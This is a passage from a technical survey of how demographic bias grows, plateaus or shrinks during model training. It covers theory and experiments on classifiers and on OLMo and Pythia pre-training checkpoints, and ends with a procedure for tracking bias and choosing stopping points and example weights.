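Here $\lambda$ is the share of examples that conflict with the shortcut, $s_0$ is the size of the task weights once the shortcut has settled, and $R(\lambda)$ is the growth rate given earlier. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If $s_0$ is 0.01, the crossing takes about 13 units of time when 10% of examples conflict, 59 when 1% do, and 404 when 0.1% do. At the learning rate of 0.05 that LaBonte and Muthukumar used in their simulations, these times are roughly 250, 1,200 and 8,100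 steps.

During the wait, the shortcut settles at the point where the model's confidence in it equals the share of aligned examples. This gives a developer a value to look for on the loss curve. If the group predicts the label with accuracy $\alpha$ and the model knows nothing else, the average loss is

$$-\alpha\log\alpha - (1 - \alpha)\log(1 - \alpha)$$

which is 0.33 for 90% and 0.056 for 99%. If the loss flattens near this value and accuracy on conflicting examples is close to zero, the model has probably learned only the group. Longer training may help, but the wait can be too long to be practical, and adding conflicting examples would shorten it.

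### Skewed predictions that more training leaves in place

Some amplification remains even when a model has learned everything that can be learned from its inputs. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) measures how much more often a classifier predicts a class than the class occurs. The measure doesn't involve demographic groups, but over-predicting a class becomes a demographic bias if the class is itself a gender, for example, or is more common in one group.

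They consider two classes whose features are independent and normally distributed. Let $p$ be the share of the more common class, $D$ the distance between the class averages in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The most accurate possible classifier then over-predicts the common class by

$$B = 1 - p - (1 - p)\,\Phi\left(\beta + \tfrac{D}{2}\right) - p\,\Phi\left(\beta - \tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{D}\log\frac{p}{1 - p}$$

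If the common class has 75% of the examples and the class averages are half a standard deviation apart, this classifier predicts the common class about 99% of the time and is right about 75% of the time. Moving the cut-off until it predicts the common class for 75% of examples removes the over-prediction but lowers accuracy to about 69%. Training cannot avoid this trade-off, which has the same cause as the exaggerated decisions in the 70/30 example. Only more informative inputs can reduce the over-prediction without lowering accuracy. On four real datasets, the over-prediction ranged from 2 percentage points, where the classes were far apart, to 12, where they were close together and one class had 78% of the examples.

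When the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier has no skew. Leino and colleagues found that models trained by SGD can still be skewed. In their artificial data, each class had one strong feature, and up to several hundred weak features all pointed towards one class. With only 100 to 1,000 training examples, SGD gave the weak features too much weight, and the model predicted that class too often. The skew grew with the number of weak features and shrank with the number of training examples.

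Leino and colleagues' comparison of training methods suggests that SGD is largely responsible for the skew. Every loss function they tried with SGD produced a similar skew, whereas a support vector machine, a different kind of linear classifier, had little when fitted by another method. They attribute the skew to models that have not yet converged, but their experiments varied the number of examples, not the number of passes through them. The results are therefore better evidence for collecting more data than for training longer on the same data.

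### Removing weak features

Leino and colleagues propose two remedies that a developer can apply to a trained model. Both rank features by influence, the average effect of a small change in a feature on the model's output. In a deep network, the features are the inputs to the last layer. Feature parity removes the least influential features that point towards the over-predicted class until both classes have the same number. The other remedy, called experts, keeps only the most influential features in each direction. It searches for how many to keep in each direction to minimize skew without increasing the error on the training data.

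The table shows results for the second remedy. The skew is the over-prediction of one class in percentage points.

| Dataset | Skew before | Skew after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive" label | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, birds and frogs | 1.8 | 0.4 | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Prostate | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0% | 59.0% |
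| Colon | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| PC/Mac | 1.6 | 1.4 | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Artificial data | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9% | 74.8% |

(The paper's text gives the original accuracy on the prostate data as 57.7%. The 52.7% in its table must be right, because a model that puts about 98% of cases in a class with 51% of the examples cannot do better than that.)

The first two rows are deep networks that the researchers had trained until convergence, so a skew can remain after a complete training run and still be removable without reducing accuracy. However, the remedy barely helped on the colon data or on the artificial data that illustrate the theory. On the artificial data, feature parity reduced the skew to 17.2 points and raised accuracy to 77.9%. A standard penalty on large weights reduced the skew further, to 5.7 points, but accuracy fell to 71.4%.

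### When groups share a model

A gap can also grow during training because the groups share one model, even if the groups are the same size and neither has a shortcut. Subramonian and colleagues show this for ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. In their setup, each group has its own labelling rule, variance and amount of label noise. The researchers measure amplification as the shared model's gap divided by the gap between separate models, the ratio described earlier.

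Model size was varied by randomly compressing or expanding the inputs into a chosen number of features, which equals the number of parameters. With more input features than examples, amplification was greatest when the model had about as many parameters as examples, and it was smaller but still present in larger models. With roughly as many input features as examples, amplification grew with model size and levelled off far above 1.

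The strength of the penalty can stand in for training time. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ learns a fraction $s/(s + \lambda)$ of a component of strength $s$, while gradient flow learns $1 - e^{-st}$ by time $t$. With $\lambda = 1/t$, both fractions are small when $st$ is small and approach 1 when it is large. Subramonian and colleagues use this approximation to predict how the ratio changes in their example, which has three input features for every four examples:

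- In models with more parameters than examples, the ratio generally rises above 1 and then levels off.
- In models with fewer parameters than examples, it generally falls below 1 and then levels off.
- When the two numbers are similar, it falls below 1 and later rises above it, so an intermediate training time or penalty gives the least amplification.

The ratio starts near 1 in every case, but only because neither kind of model has learned much yet, so the lack of amplification at an early checkpoint is not a good reason to choose it. The approximation is also imprecise, since earlier theory guarantees only that the error under gradient flow is at most 1.69 times the error under ridge regression, although the two are usually closer. The prediction is more useful for deciding which checkpoints to examine than for choosing one without testing it.

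Training one network on both groups can also reduce the gap between them. In an experiment with red and green handwritten digits, Subramonian and colleagues flipped 5% of the training labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. The gap was large when they trained a separate network for each color, because the green network learned from much worse labels. In a shared network, the cleaner red labels improved results on the green digits, and the gap stayed small throughout training.

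Increasing the model's size does not always close a gap either. In another example, half of the features varied only in the minority group. For some ratios of features to examples, the minority's error levelled off above the majority's no matter how large the model was. The theory assumes normally distributed inputs and a model without nonlinear units, so it shows that such gaps are possible but cannot predict their size in a modern network.

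### Large models that memorise

The influential paper *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) suggested that larger models were worse for minorities. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare. They used reweighting, which multiplies the loss of some examples so that small groups count for more. The narrowest network had a worst-group error, the highest error for any combination of label and group, of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error of more than 60%, despite having lower average error.

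Sagawa and colleagues attribute the result to how many examples a model has to memorise. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples are conflicting and the task features give the wrong answer for 20% of examples. A large model can fit the data perfectly by using the group and memorising 50 examples, or by using the task features and memorising 200. If training favours the solution with less memorising, the model uses the group and fails on new conflicting examples. In their simulations, larger models did worse on the minority only when the majority was large enough and the group signal was clear enough relative to the task signal.

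The same reasoning suggests discarding some of the aligned examples. If the developer discards 900 of them, 50 examples of each kind remain. A model that uses the group must still memorise 50 examples, but one that uses the task features now has to memorise only 20. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset of 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than any reweighted network achieved with all the data.

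Later work narrowed the conclusion about size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that larger networks trained without reweighting did no worse on the worst group, and that larger pretrained networks often did better. On Waterbirds, ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than ResNet-18. These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who had also found that networks trained without reweighting did badly on the worst group at every size. For regression, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) concludes that larger models generally improve or stabilise minority performance.

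LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of model size depends on how the developer balances the classes. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 40 percentage points. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. On CelebA and on a collection of online comments, models lost worst-group accuracy as training continued if the rarer class was sampled more often or given more weight. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfitted the few examples in the smallest group.

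Memorisation can also prevent a trained model from using helpful features it has learned. *FairDropout* (2025) describes a training method that concentrates memorisation in certain units, which the developer can then switch off. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45% with these units on, much as in ordinary training, and at about 80% with them off. The network had already learned features that worked for the smallest group, so longer ordinary training was the wrong remedy.

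### What to expect from a longer run

A developer can often tell these cases apart by continuing a run for a while and plotting each group's loss on held-out data. The table lists the loss path to expect under each condition and an observation that would support the diagnosis. Several conditions can apply to the same run, so the paths may overlap.

| Condition | Expected path of the bias as the average loss falls | Observation that would confirm it |
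|---|---|---|
| The group is easier to recognise than the task, and conflicting examples are fairly common | Rises early, then falls | Held-out loss on conflicting examples peaks and then falls |
| The group is easier to recognise, and conflicting examples are very rare | Stays high for a long time | The average loss flattens near the group-only value, and accuracy on conflicting examples is near zero |
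| One group has stronger inputs and the other has more examples | Changes direction | The groups' loss curves cross, and the loss of the group that was ahead may rise |
| A group is small, but the model can fit it | Falls late | The small group's held-out loss keeps falling after the average has almost stopped |
| The inputs carry little information about the label | Levels off above zero in decisions | The BiasAmp score is positive for decisions but near zero for average probabilities |
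| There are few examples and many weak features | Remains after convergence | The skew shrinks when the developer adds data or removes weak features |
| The model memorises conflicting examples | Disappears on training data but not on new data | Training accuracy is near 100% for every group, while the held-out gap stays the same |
| Groups with different rules share a model with about as many parameters as examples | Falls below the separate-model baseline, then rises above it | The ratio of the shared gap to the separate gap is lowest at an intermediate checkpoint |

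## Tracking bias through language model pre-training

The checks described so far rely on examples with a known group and a correct label. In pre-training, a language model learns from ordinary text, and nobody can divide its loss neatly into aligned and conflicting examples. Researchers therefore run bias tests on saved checkpoints and compare the results with how well each checkpoint predicts text.

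Yahia and colleagues did this for OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and for a 1-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI released with many checkpoints for studying training. In all of them, stereotype preference scores rose early in pre-training and changed much less afterwards. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) found that bias also appeared early and then stabilised in a small model trained on about 100 million words, while performance improved more gradually.

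### Bias against steps and bias against loss

The table shows bias and loss for OLMo 2 1B through pre-training. The bias rows are stereotype preference scores on a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 sentence pairs. The loss row is the logarithm of the model's published perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| | Step 0 | Step 10,000 | Step 130,000 | Step 1,907,359 |
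|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pre-training | 0% | 0.5% | 6.8% | 100% |
| Loss on LAMBADA | above 9.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| All pairs | 46.1% | 54.9% | 58.1% | 59.7% |
| Gender | 56.9% | 59.7% | 63.4% | 64.7% |
| Race or colour | 52.6% | 55.5% | 58.5% | 59.4% |
| Religion | 20.7% | 34.2% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Disability | 52.3% | 73.8% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Socioeconomic status | 47.4% | 67.9% | 63.2% | 71.1% |

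The overall score rose by 12 points in the first 130,000 steps and by 1.6 points in the remaining 1.8 million. Almost two thirds of the total rise came before step 10,000. Yahia and colleagues conclude that the model acquired most of its bias in the first 6.8% of pre-training and that the bias then levelled off.

The plateau is less clear when one compares bias with loss instead of steps, because the loss also falls fastest at the start. Between steps 10,000 and 130,000, the bias score rose by 3.2 points while the loss fell by about 0.7. From then until the end of training, the score rose by 1.6 points while the loss fell by about 0.3. In both periods the score rose by 4 or 5 points for each unit the loss fell, so bias grew more slowly later only because the loss was falling more slowly.

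The later rise is small enough that it could be due to chance. With 1,677 pairs, each score has a margin of error of a little over 2 points, and neighbouring checkpoints often differ by a point or more. Averaging several checkpoints removes some of this noise. The six checkpoints from step 110,000 to step 160,000 average 57.7%, and the last six average 59.6%, so the slow rise is probably real.

Yahia and colleagues also calculated the correlation between bias and performance on LAMBADA across checkpoints. For bias measured on CrowS-Pairs, it was 0.96 over the first ten checkpoints of pre-training and 0.90 over all forty. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so the result doesn't show that better prediction causes bias. Trhlik and colleagues similarly found that finished models that performed better on language tests tended to have higher bias scores, with a correlation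 of 0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across sixteen standard ones.

### Scores from barely trained models

OLMo 2 1B scored 20.7% for religion and 56.9% for gender before training, even though an untrained model should have no stereotypes. The scoring method is the likely reason. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so a sentence's probability depends mainly on its number of tokens. Yahia and colleagues divide the logarithm of that probability by the sentence's length in bytes. The untrained model therefore tends to favour the sentence with fewer tokens per byte, and the names of some groups split into more tokens than others.

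The score at step 0 is therefore a better baseline than 50%. The religion score more than doubled during training but never reached 50%, so a researcher who looked only for scores above 50% would have missed one of the largest changes. The gender score was above 50% before training began and rose by only 8 points. In Pythia 1B, it was 57.8% at the start and 58.4% at the end. The model may still have learned gender stereotypes during training, because a similar percentage can come from a different set of pairs.

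Scores can also swing widely before a model has learned much language. Pythia 1B's score for race fell from 43.9% to 26.2% in the first 64 steps, then rose to 44.5% by step 256. According to research cited in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), language models learn how common words are before they learn how words combine. The swing may therefore reflect the frequency of the words in each pair rather than demographic bias.

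Van der Wal and colleagues tracked gender in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender agreement, such as matching "herself" to a woman's name, and at the same time shifted suddenly towards words that identify men. The gender score on CrowS-Pairs also rose around then, though less sharply. All of this happened within the first 0.7% of training, so checkpoints saved only every 1,000 steps would have captured just the result of the shift.

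Some tests do not work on early checkpoints. BBQ, for example, requires the model to answer multiple-choice questions about pairs of people, but Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly favoured particular answer letters whatever the question. Stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters, so a model that always answers "A" gets a bias score near zero.

### Links between preferences and the corpus

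Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes early because stereotypes are frequent word combinations, and learning frequent combinations is how a model begins to predict text. To test this, they measured how strongly the words in each benchmark item were associated in the training corpus. For a group word $u$ and an attribute word $v$, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

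$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{N\,(n_{uv}+1)}{(n_u+1)(n_v+1)}$$

Here $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the counts of $u$ and $v$, $n_{uv}$ is the number of times $u$ occurs within 40 words of $v$, and $N$ is the number of words in the sample. The added ones avoid taking the logarithm of zero. For each item, the researchers subtracted the PMI of the anti-stereotyped attribute from that of the stereotyped one. In the StereoSet item about girls, the difference is 1 if "girls" occurs near "soft" twice as often as near "determined", after allowing for how common the two adjectives are.

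They then calculated the rank correlation between these differences and the model's preferences. A model may favour a word because it is common, or a sentence because it is short, so they first removed the part of each ranking that word frequency and sentence length could predict. There was no correlation at step 0, but from step 2,000 onwards it was positive and statistically significant for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In OLMo 2 1B, the correlation rose sharply early in pre-training and then stayed fairly stable.

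At step 2,000, about 0.1% of the way through pre-training, OLMo 2 1B's preferences already followed the corpus to some extent, although its overall CrowS-Pairs score of 47.7% looked unbiased. The correlation between the model's preferences and the corpus can therefore reveal a learned bias before the overall score does.

A rank correlation cannot show amplification, however, because it depends only on the order of the items and would stay the same if the model doubled the strength of every preference. The correlation may also have other causes, since words that often occur together may share other properties that the model has learned.

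In an earlier study, *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) looked in more detail at the order in which a model picks up such associations. They trained a small LSTM, an older type of language model, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. At first, the bias in the model's internal representation of an occupation depended mostly on how often the occupation appeared in the text. Later, the occupation's association with gendered words became more important. The model linked "nurse", which occurred 783 times, to women earlier than it did "receptionist", which occurred 66 times.

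The two measures of bias in that study also diverged during training. Bias in the word representations kept growing well after the first pass through the data, while bias measured by a test of sentence similarity levelled off during that pass.

### How much the random seed matters

Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, each trained with a different seed. The scores of all ten followed a similar path, rising rapidly and then staying fairly stable. Final scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet.

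The much wider spread of 19 points for physical appearance amounts to only 14 of the 72 pairs in that category of the revised benchmark. If each model had chosen at random on every pair, favouring the stereotype 57% of the time, the standard deviation between models would have been about 5.8 points. The actual figure was 5.9, so the spread is weak evidence that the models differ in how they treat people's appearance.

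If choices on the 320 gender pairs had been random, the standard deviation across seeds would have been about 2.8 points, but it was 1.3. Different seeds therefore tend to produce the same preferences on many of these pairs. Comparing the actual spread with the spread expected from random choices is a simple way to tell which categories are stable enough to track.

Van der Wal and colleagues had already found that two of the ten runs, seeds 3 and 4, suffered sudden jumps in the loss and ended with unusually poor accuracy. Those two models have the lowest CrowS-Pairs scores of the ten, 50.1% and 48.8%. Without them, the range shrinks from 3.9 points to 2.0. Seed 3 is also the closest to the supposed ideal of 50%, so a developer who picked the seed with the best bias score would have picked a damaged model.

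Individual associations vary more than overall scores. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, had BERT and RoBERTa fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about 923 professions. They tracked the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" through the second half of training, well after the loss had levelled off. In RoBERTa, the standard deviation of this ratio over time was between 21% and 95% of its average, depending on the profession. In BERT, the ratios from runs with different seeds correlated at only about 0.60. Showing that a model has become more biased about nurses or engineers therefore requires more than two checkpoints and one seed.

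### A late gap in Pythia-6.9b

The studies of sentence pairs suggest that little changes after the early rise, but Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, found a change much later. They tested Pythia-6.9b, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, on sentences from WinoBias. Each sentence mentions one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female occupation, and has a pronoun that clearly refers to one of the two people. In one prompt, they asked the model whether the gender of that person was "male", "female" or "not specified". In another, they asked the same question about the other person, for whom the right answer is "not specified".

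Until about step 80,000 of 143,000, the model did about equally well on prompts with the answer "male" and prompts with the answer "female". After that, a performance gap opened as the model became better at the "male" prompts and more confident about them.

Patel and colleagues used two measures, Average Rank and accuracy. Average Rank is the correct answer's position when the model's entire vocabulary is sorted by probability, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. Accuracy counts only whether the correct answer came first, so it doesn't change when that answer moves from 400th place to 3rd. In the much smaller Pythia-160m, accuracy on "female" prompts stayed close to zero for most of training, while the average rank went up and down and was best at around step 100,000.

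The second measure, Jensen-Shannon Divergence by Parts (JSD-P), takes confidence into account. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, considering only the three options, the published formula for a single prompt reduces to

$$\text{JSD-P} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{2}{1+p} + p\log\frac{2p}{1+p}\right]$$

This is zero when the model is certain of the right answer, and it grows as $p$ falls. Averaging it separately over "male" and "female" prompts gives two numbers, and the difference between them is the group gap. Suppose a model ignores the sentence and gives the same three probabilities every time:

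| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "male", "female", "not specified" | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 |
| Answer with the highest probability | always "male" | always "male" |
| Accuracy on "male" and "female" prompts | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| JSD-P on "male" and "female" prompts | 0.08, 0.09 | 0.00, 0.25 |
| Gap in JSD-P | 0.01 | 0.25 |

A forced-choice score is identical at both checkpoints because the model's most likely answer doesn't change, but the gap in JSD-P rises from 0.01 to 0.25. If the model samples its answers according to their probabilities, users see "male" 36% of the time at the earlier checkpoint and 90% at the later one. On the real model, Patel and colleagues compared JSD-P with a forced-choice measure that records how often the model picks the stereotypical answer. That measure drifted slightly throughout training and showed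 no visible change at step 80,000.

The stereotype preference scores of Yahia and colleagues are also forced-choice, so the preferences could have kept strengthening after the scores plateaued. But the metric may not be the only reason the results differ, because Patel and colleagues also used a larger model and a different task. Running both kinds of measure on the same checkpoints would show which of these factors matters.

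Patel and colleagues estimate that stopping at about step 80,000 would have reduced the gap in JSD-P by 92.5%, from 0.73 to 0.05, while lowering accuracy on LAMBADA by 1.7%. The published formula cannot produce a gap of 0.73, since its maximum is about 0.35 with natural logarithms and 0.5 with base 2. The figures must be on another scale, though multiplying every value by a constant would not change the percentage reduction.

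There are other reasons for caution about the stopping point. The evidence comes from one training run. The five seeds changed only the order of the answer options, so the significance tests do not cover differences between training runs. The researchers also chose the checkpoint using the same prompts on which they report the improvement, and they warn that stopping there could unintentionally affect other kinds of bias. Pythia's learning rate declines over a schedule planned for 143,000 steps. A run planned to end at step 80,000 would have a lower learning rate by then and might produce a different model.

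The gap may not reflect stronger stereotypes about occupations either. Patel and colleagues measured Average Rank on sentences that match the stereotypes, where relying on stereotypes would help the model to answer "female" as well as "male". A general drift towards the word "male" would explain the result better. The results on prompts with no stated gender also support this explanation. On these prompts, Pythia-6.9b gave more probability to the two gendered answers than Pythia-160m did, especially to "male", and the difference was significant throughout training. Larger models may therefore assume a gender more readily, but comparing two models cannot establish a trend with size.

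### Comparing a finished model with its corpus

Neither a plateau nor a late gap shows whether the model is more biased than its training text. Thaler and colleagues tested this by comparing texts generated by OLMo 7B with its training corpus, Dolma. They based the corpus counts on a sample of 100,000 documents for each occupation, and generated over 3 million texts from the base model and two fine-tuned versions. About a million of these came from the base model, which generated 50 texts for every combination of 220 occupations, 23 prompts and four ways of sampling words.

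Women's share in the base model's texts was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than in the corpus. The drop was 15.7 points for farming, fishing and forestry, 14.1 for installation and repair, and 12.6 for healthcare practitioners. Women's share rose only for cleaning occupations, by 2.7 points.

These numbers measure changes in women's share, and a drop can strengthen or weaken a stereotype depending on which way the corpus leans. In repair work, where the corpus already favours men, a drop widens the imbalance. In personal care, where the corpus favours women, women's share fell by 5.6 points, and the model's texts ended up closer to an even split than the corpus was. Across occupations, the study found that the average distance from an even split grew from 25 points in the corpus to 35 points in the base model's texts. Most occupations in the corpus lean towards men, so the overall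 drop in women's share mainly exaggerated existing imbalances.

The way the model samples words could cause part of the increase. Three of the four sampling methods favour likely words more than the model's own probabilities do. For example, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 turns a 60:40 preference into about 64:36. However, sampling method and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share, so sampling is unlikely to be the main cause.

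A more serious problem is that the counting methods differed between corpus and output. Wang and Russakovsky point out that in "She went to see the doctor", the pronoun does not refer to the doctor. Suppose women make up 20% of the workers in an occupation in the corpus, but 30% of the gendered words near the occupation refer to other people, half of them women. The count would then put women's share at 29%. A model that matched the true 20% in its output would seem to have lowered women's share by 9 points, about the size of the average drop that Thaler and colleagues found.

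Discarding generated texts that mention both genders can exaggerate an imbalance too. If every text mentions two people, and each is independently a woman 30% of the time, 9% of the texts mention only women and 49% mention only men. Discarding the mixed texts lowers women's share from 30% to 16%. These examples use invented numbers, but they show that different counting rules alone could produce a drop as large as the one in the study. The amplification in OLMo 7B is therefore plausible but not certain.

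### Learning the data or exaggerating them

As in the earlier 70/30 example, a growing bias becomes amplification only when it exceeds the bias in the data, so detecting amplification requires a comparison with the corpus. Suppose women make up 30% of the engineers in the training text, and 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% of the engineers in the model's output at four successive checkpoints. The bias grows throughout, but it matches the data at the third checkpoint and exceeds it only at the fourth.

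The loss on predicting an engineer's gender falls as the model learns the bias in the training text, then rises if the model exaggerates it. If the model has no other information about the engineer's gender, its average loss on that choice is 0.69 when it gives women a probability of 50%, 0.61 at 30%, which is the rate in the training text, and 0.64 at 20%. The total loss can still fall while the model exaggerates the bias, because the model may be improving on other predictions. Amplification in generated text can also come from prompts that differ from the training text, or from a sampling method that favours likely words.

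The table compares what each kind of study can establish.

| Comparison | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choices between sentences at successive checkpoints | Yahia and colleagues | When the model starts to favour stereotyped sentences | How strong the preferences are, and whether the corpus is equally biased |
| Model preferences and word associations in the corpus | Yahia and colleagues | Whether the model's preferences follow the corpus | Whether they are stronger than the corpus would justify |
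| Confidence in "male" and "female" answers at successive checkpoints | Patel and colleagues | When performance on the two answers separates | Whether the training text accounts for the gap |
| Generated text and the corpus | Thaler and colleagues | Whether the output is more skewed than the data, if the counts match | When the excess appeared, because the study tests only finished models |

A comparison of the model with its training corpus at each of many checkpoints is missing. It would show whether the slow rise in OLMo 2 1B, or the late gap in Pythia-6.9b, moves the model closer to its training text or further from it.

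### A procedure for tracking bias

A developer with access to the checkpoints and the training text can make that comparison as follows.

1. **Space the checkpoints unevenly.** Save steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps up to about 10,000, and after that at intervals of 5% of the run. The early checkpoints capture the rapid changes, and the later ones can reveal a gap like the one in Pythia-6.9b. When a result looks unusual, save or test more checkpoints on either side of it.

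2. **Check that each checkpoint works.** Three early checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B performed like an untrained model, although those around them did not, and Yahia and colleagues excluded them. They also found that the released base version of OLMo 2 1B had almost nothing in common, weight for weight, with the checkpoint from which the developers had made the assistant version. Comparing the weights of neighbouring checkpoints can catch such mistakes.

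3. **Plot bias against held-out loss as well as steps.** If the bias levels off against steps but not against loss, it may grow again when the model improves further. Use the score at step 0 as a reference for each category, and average several neighbouring checkpoints before interpreting a change of one or two points.

4. **Measure both choices and confidence.** Record the percentage of stereotyped choices, the average difference in log probability between the two sentences, and a measure such as JSD-P for questions with a correct answer. Report the results for each group separately, together with the number of test items. Include swapped or neutral versions of the items to find preferences that have nothing to do with the group.

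5. **Train several seeds of a smaller model.** Five to ten runs give a rough idea of how much a score varies by chance. Trhlik and colleagues reduced the cost of one run from over 500 GPU-hours for the language model BERT to just over 30 for a small substitute. Examine any run with jumps in its loss separately. Small models may not reproduce a late change in a large one, so the full model still needs its own checkpoints.

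6. **Build the corpus baseline with the same rules as the output measure.** Apply one classifier to the generated texts and to corpus passages of the same length. It should identify the gender of the person in question, not just count nearby words. If the mixture of data changes during training, sample only what the model has seen up to each checkpoint.

7. **Generate text from each checkpoint without altering the probabilities.** Use a temperature of 1 and no cut-off on unlikely words, and give the model the openings of real passages from the corpus alongside artificial prompts. Fifty texts for each of 220 occupations make 11,000 texts, enough to estimate women's average share to within about one point if nearly all of them reveal the person's gender. Very early checkpoints produce little usable text, so their probabilities for "he" and "she" after the same openings are a better guide.

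8. **Compare the output with the baseline in the direction of the existing bias.** For each occupation, subtract the corpus share from the output share, and reverse the sign where the group is under-represented in the corpus. Treat the result as amplification only if it is above zero for several checkpoints in a row and exceeds the variation between seeds. If it is below zero but rising, the model is still learning the bias in its data.

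## Changing training length, weights and sampling

A developer who knows what causes a gap between groups can often reduce it without new data, by changing how long the model trains, how much each example counts or which examples it trains on most often. No single change works for every cause, and some changes cancel each other out.

### When to stop

Bachoc and colleagues found that small groups often catch up late in training, which is a reason to keep training. Patel and colleagues found a gap in Pythia-6.9b that opened late, which is a reason to choose an earlier checkpoint. These findings may not conflict, because the gaps had different causes. In the first case, the model was still learning the small group, while in the second, the model kept improving more at one answer than at the other. The measures also differed, since Bachoc and colleagues counted correct answers, while the gap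 Patel and colleagues found was clearest in the model's confidence.

How long to train usually depends on the held-out loss of the worse-off group. If that loss is still falling, longer training helps the group, even if another group is improving faster. If it has started to rise, an earlier checkpoint is better for the group. A developer who cares most about the gap between groups, perhaps because the groups compete for the same places, may want to stop while the loss is still falling if the other group is improving faster.

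The average loss is a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint that works well for a small group. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images in CelebA, or 0.85%. A model could misclassify all of them and still be 99% accurate, so the other images almost entirely determine which checkpoint has the lowest average loss.

The performance gap between groups also shrinks when the better-off group gets worse, so the gap alone is not a safe stopping rule. *MultiFair* (2025), a paper on a training method for medical classifiers, reports that overfitting began to hurt validation performance after five or six epochs, while the gaps between groups were still shrinking.

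Many developers use a patience rule, which ends training when a validation score has not improved for a set number of checks, and the same score determines which checkpoint they keep. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compares this with choosing a checkpoint after training ends. On a set of tabular datasets, the patience rule generally led to checkpoints further from the best one, especially when the stopping score was the metric the developer wanted to maximise. The study did not examine demographic groups, but the problem is likely to be worse for small groups, because their accuracy fluctuates and can easily seem to have stopped improving. Training for a fixed number of steps and then choosing among the saved checkpoints avoids this problem.

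One good checkpoint is weak evidence for a particular training length. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network to predict income from US census data and measured the gap in error rates between women and men. The gap kept swinging from one epoch to the next long after accuracy had settled. When the researchers changed the starting parameters but kept the order of the examples, the gap rose and fell almost identically in all 50 runs, with an average correlation of about 0.94. When they changed the order instead, the runs no longer showed this shared pattern.

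The gap at a checkpoint depends heavily on the last few batches, and Ganesh and colleagues could raise or lower it within one epoch by choosing the order of the batches. A developer comparing two training lengths should therefore average the gap over neighbouring checkpoints and several seeds.

### How weights change the order of learning

Reweighting changes the loss to

$$L_{\text{RW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \omega_i \ell_i$$

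where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\omega_i$ is its weight. The usual weight is the inverse of the group's share of the data, so a group that is ten times smaller gets ten times the weight.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain how weights affect the speed of learning. The groups in their analysis are classes. Half are common and half are rare, and each common class has $R$ times as many examples as each rare one. They simplify the network by treating its internal representation of each training example as a vector that training can adjust directly. The network's outputs are the matrix product $WH$, where $H$ contains these vectors and $W$ is the last layer. Training fits $WH$ to a matrix $Z$ of correct labels.

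A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits $Z$ into separate patterns. Each pattern is a distinction that the model has to learn, and its singular value $\sigma_i$ measures its strength. If the starting parameters have size $e^{-\delta}$, the model has learned a fraction

$$a_i(t) = \frac{e^{2\sigma_i t}}{e^{2\sigma_i t} + \sigma_i e^{2\delta} - 1}$$

of pattern $i$ by time $t$. When $\delta$ is large, this fraction stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to 1, at a time proportional to $1/\sigma_i$. The patterns that separate common classes from each other have singular values $\sqrt{R}$ times as large as those that separate rare classes, so the model learns them $\sqrt{R}$ times sooner.

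Weights multiply the speed at which the model learns each pattern by a factor $\lambda_i$, so the learning time becomes $1/(\lambda_i\sigma_i)$. The table applies the theory to two common and two rare classes with $R = 10$, using weights inversely proportional to the square root of each class's frequency. Times are in multiples of $\delta$.

| Distinction | Singular value | Learning time without weights | Learning time with weights |
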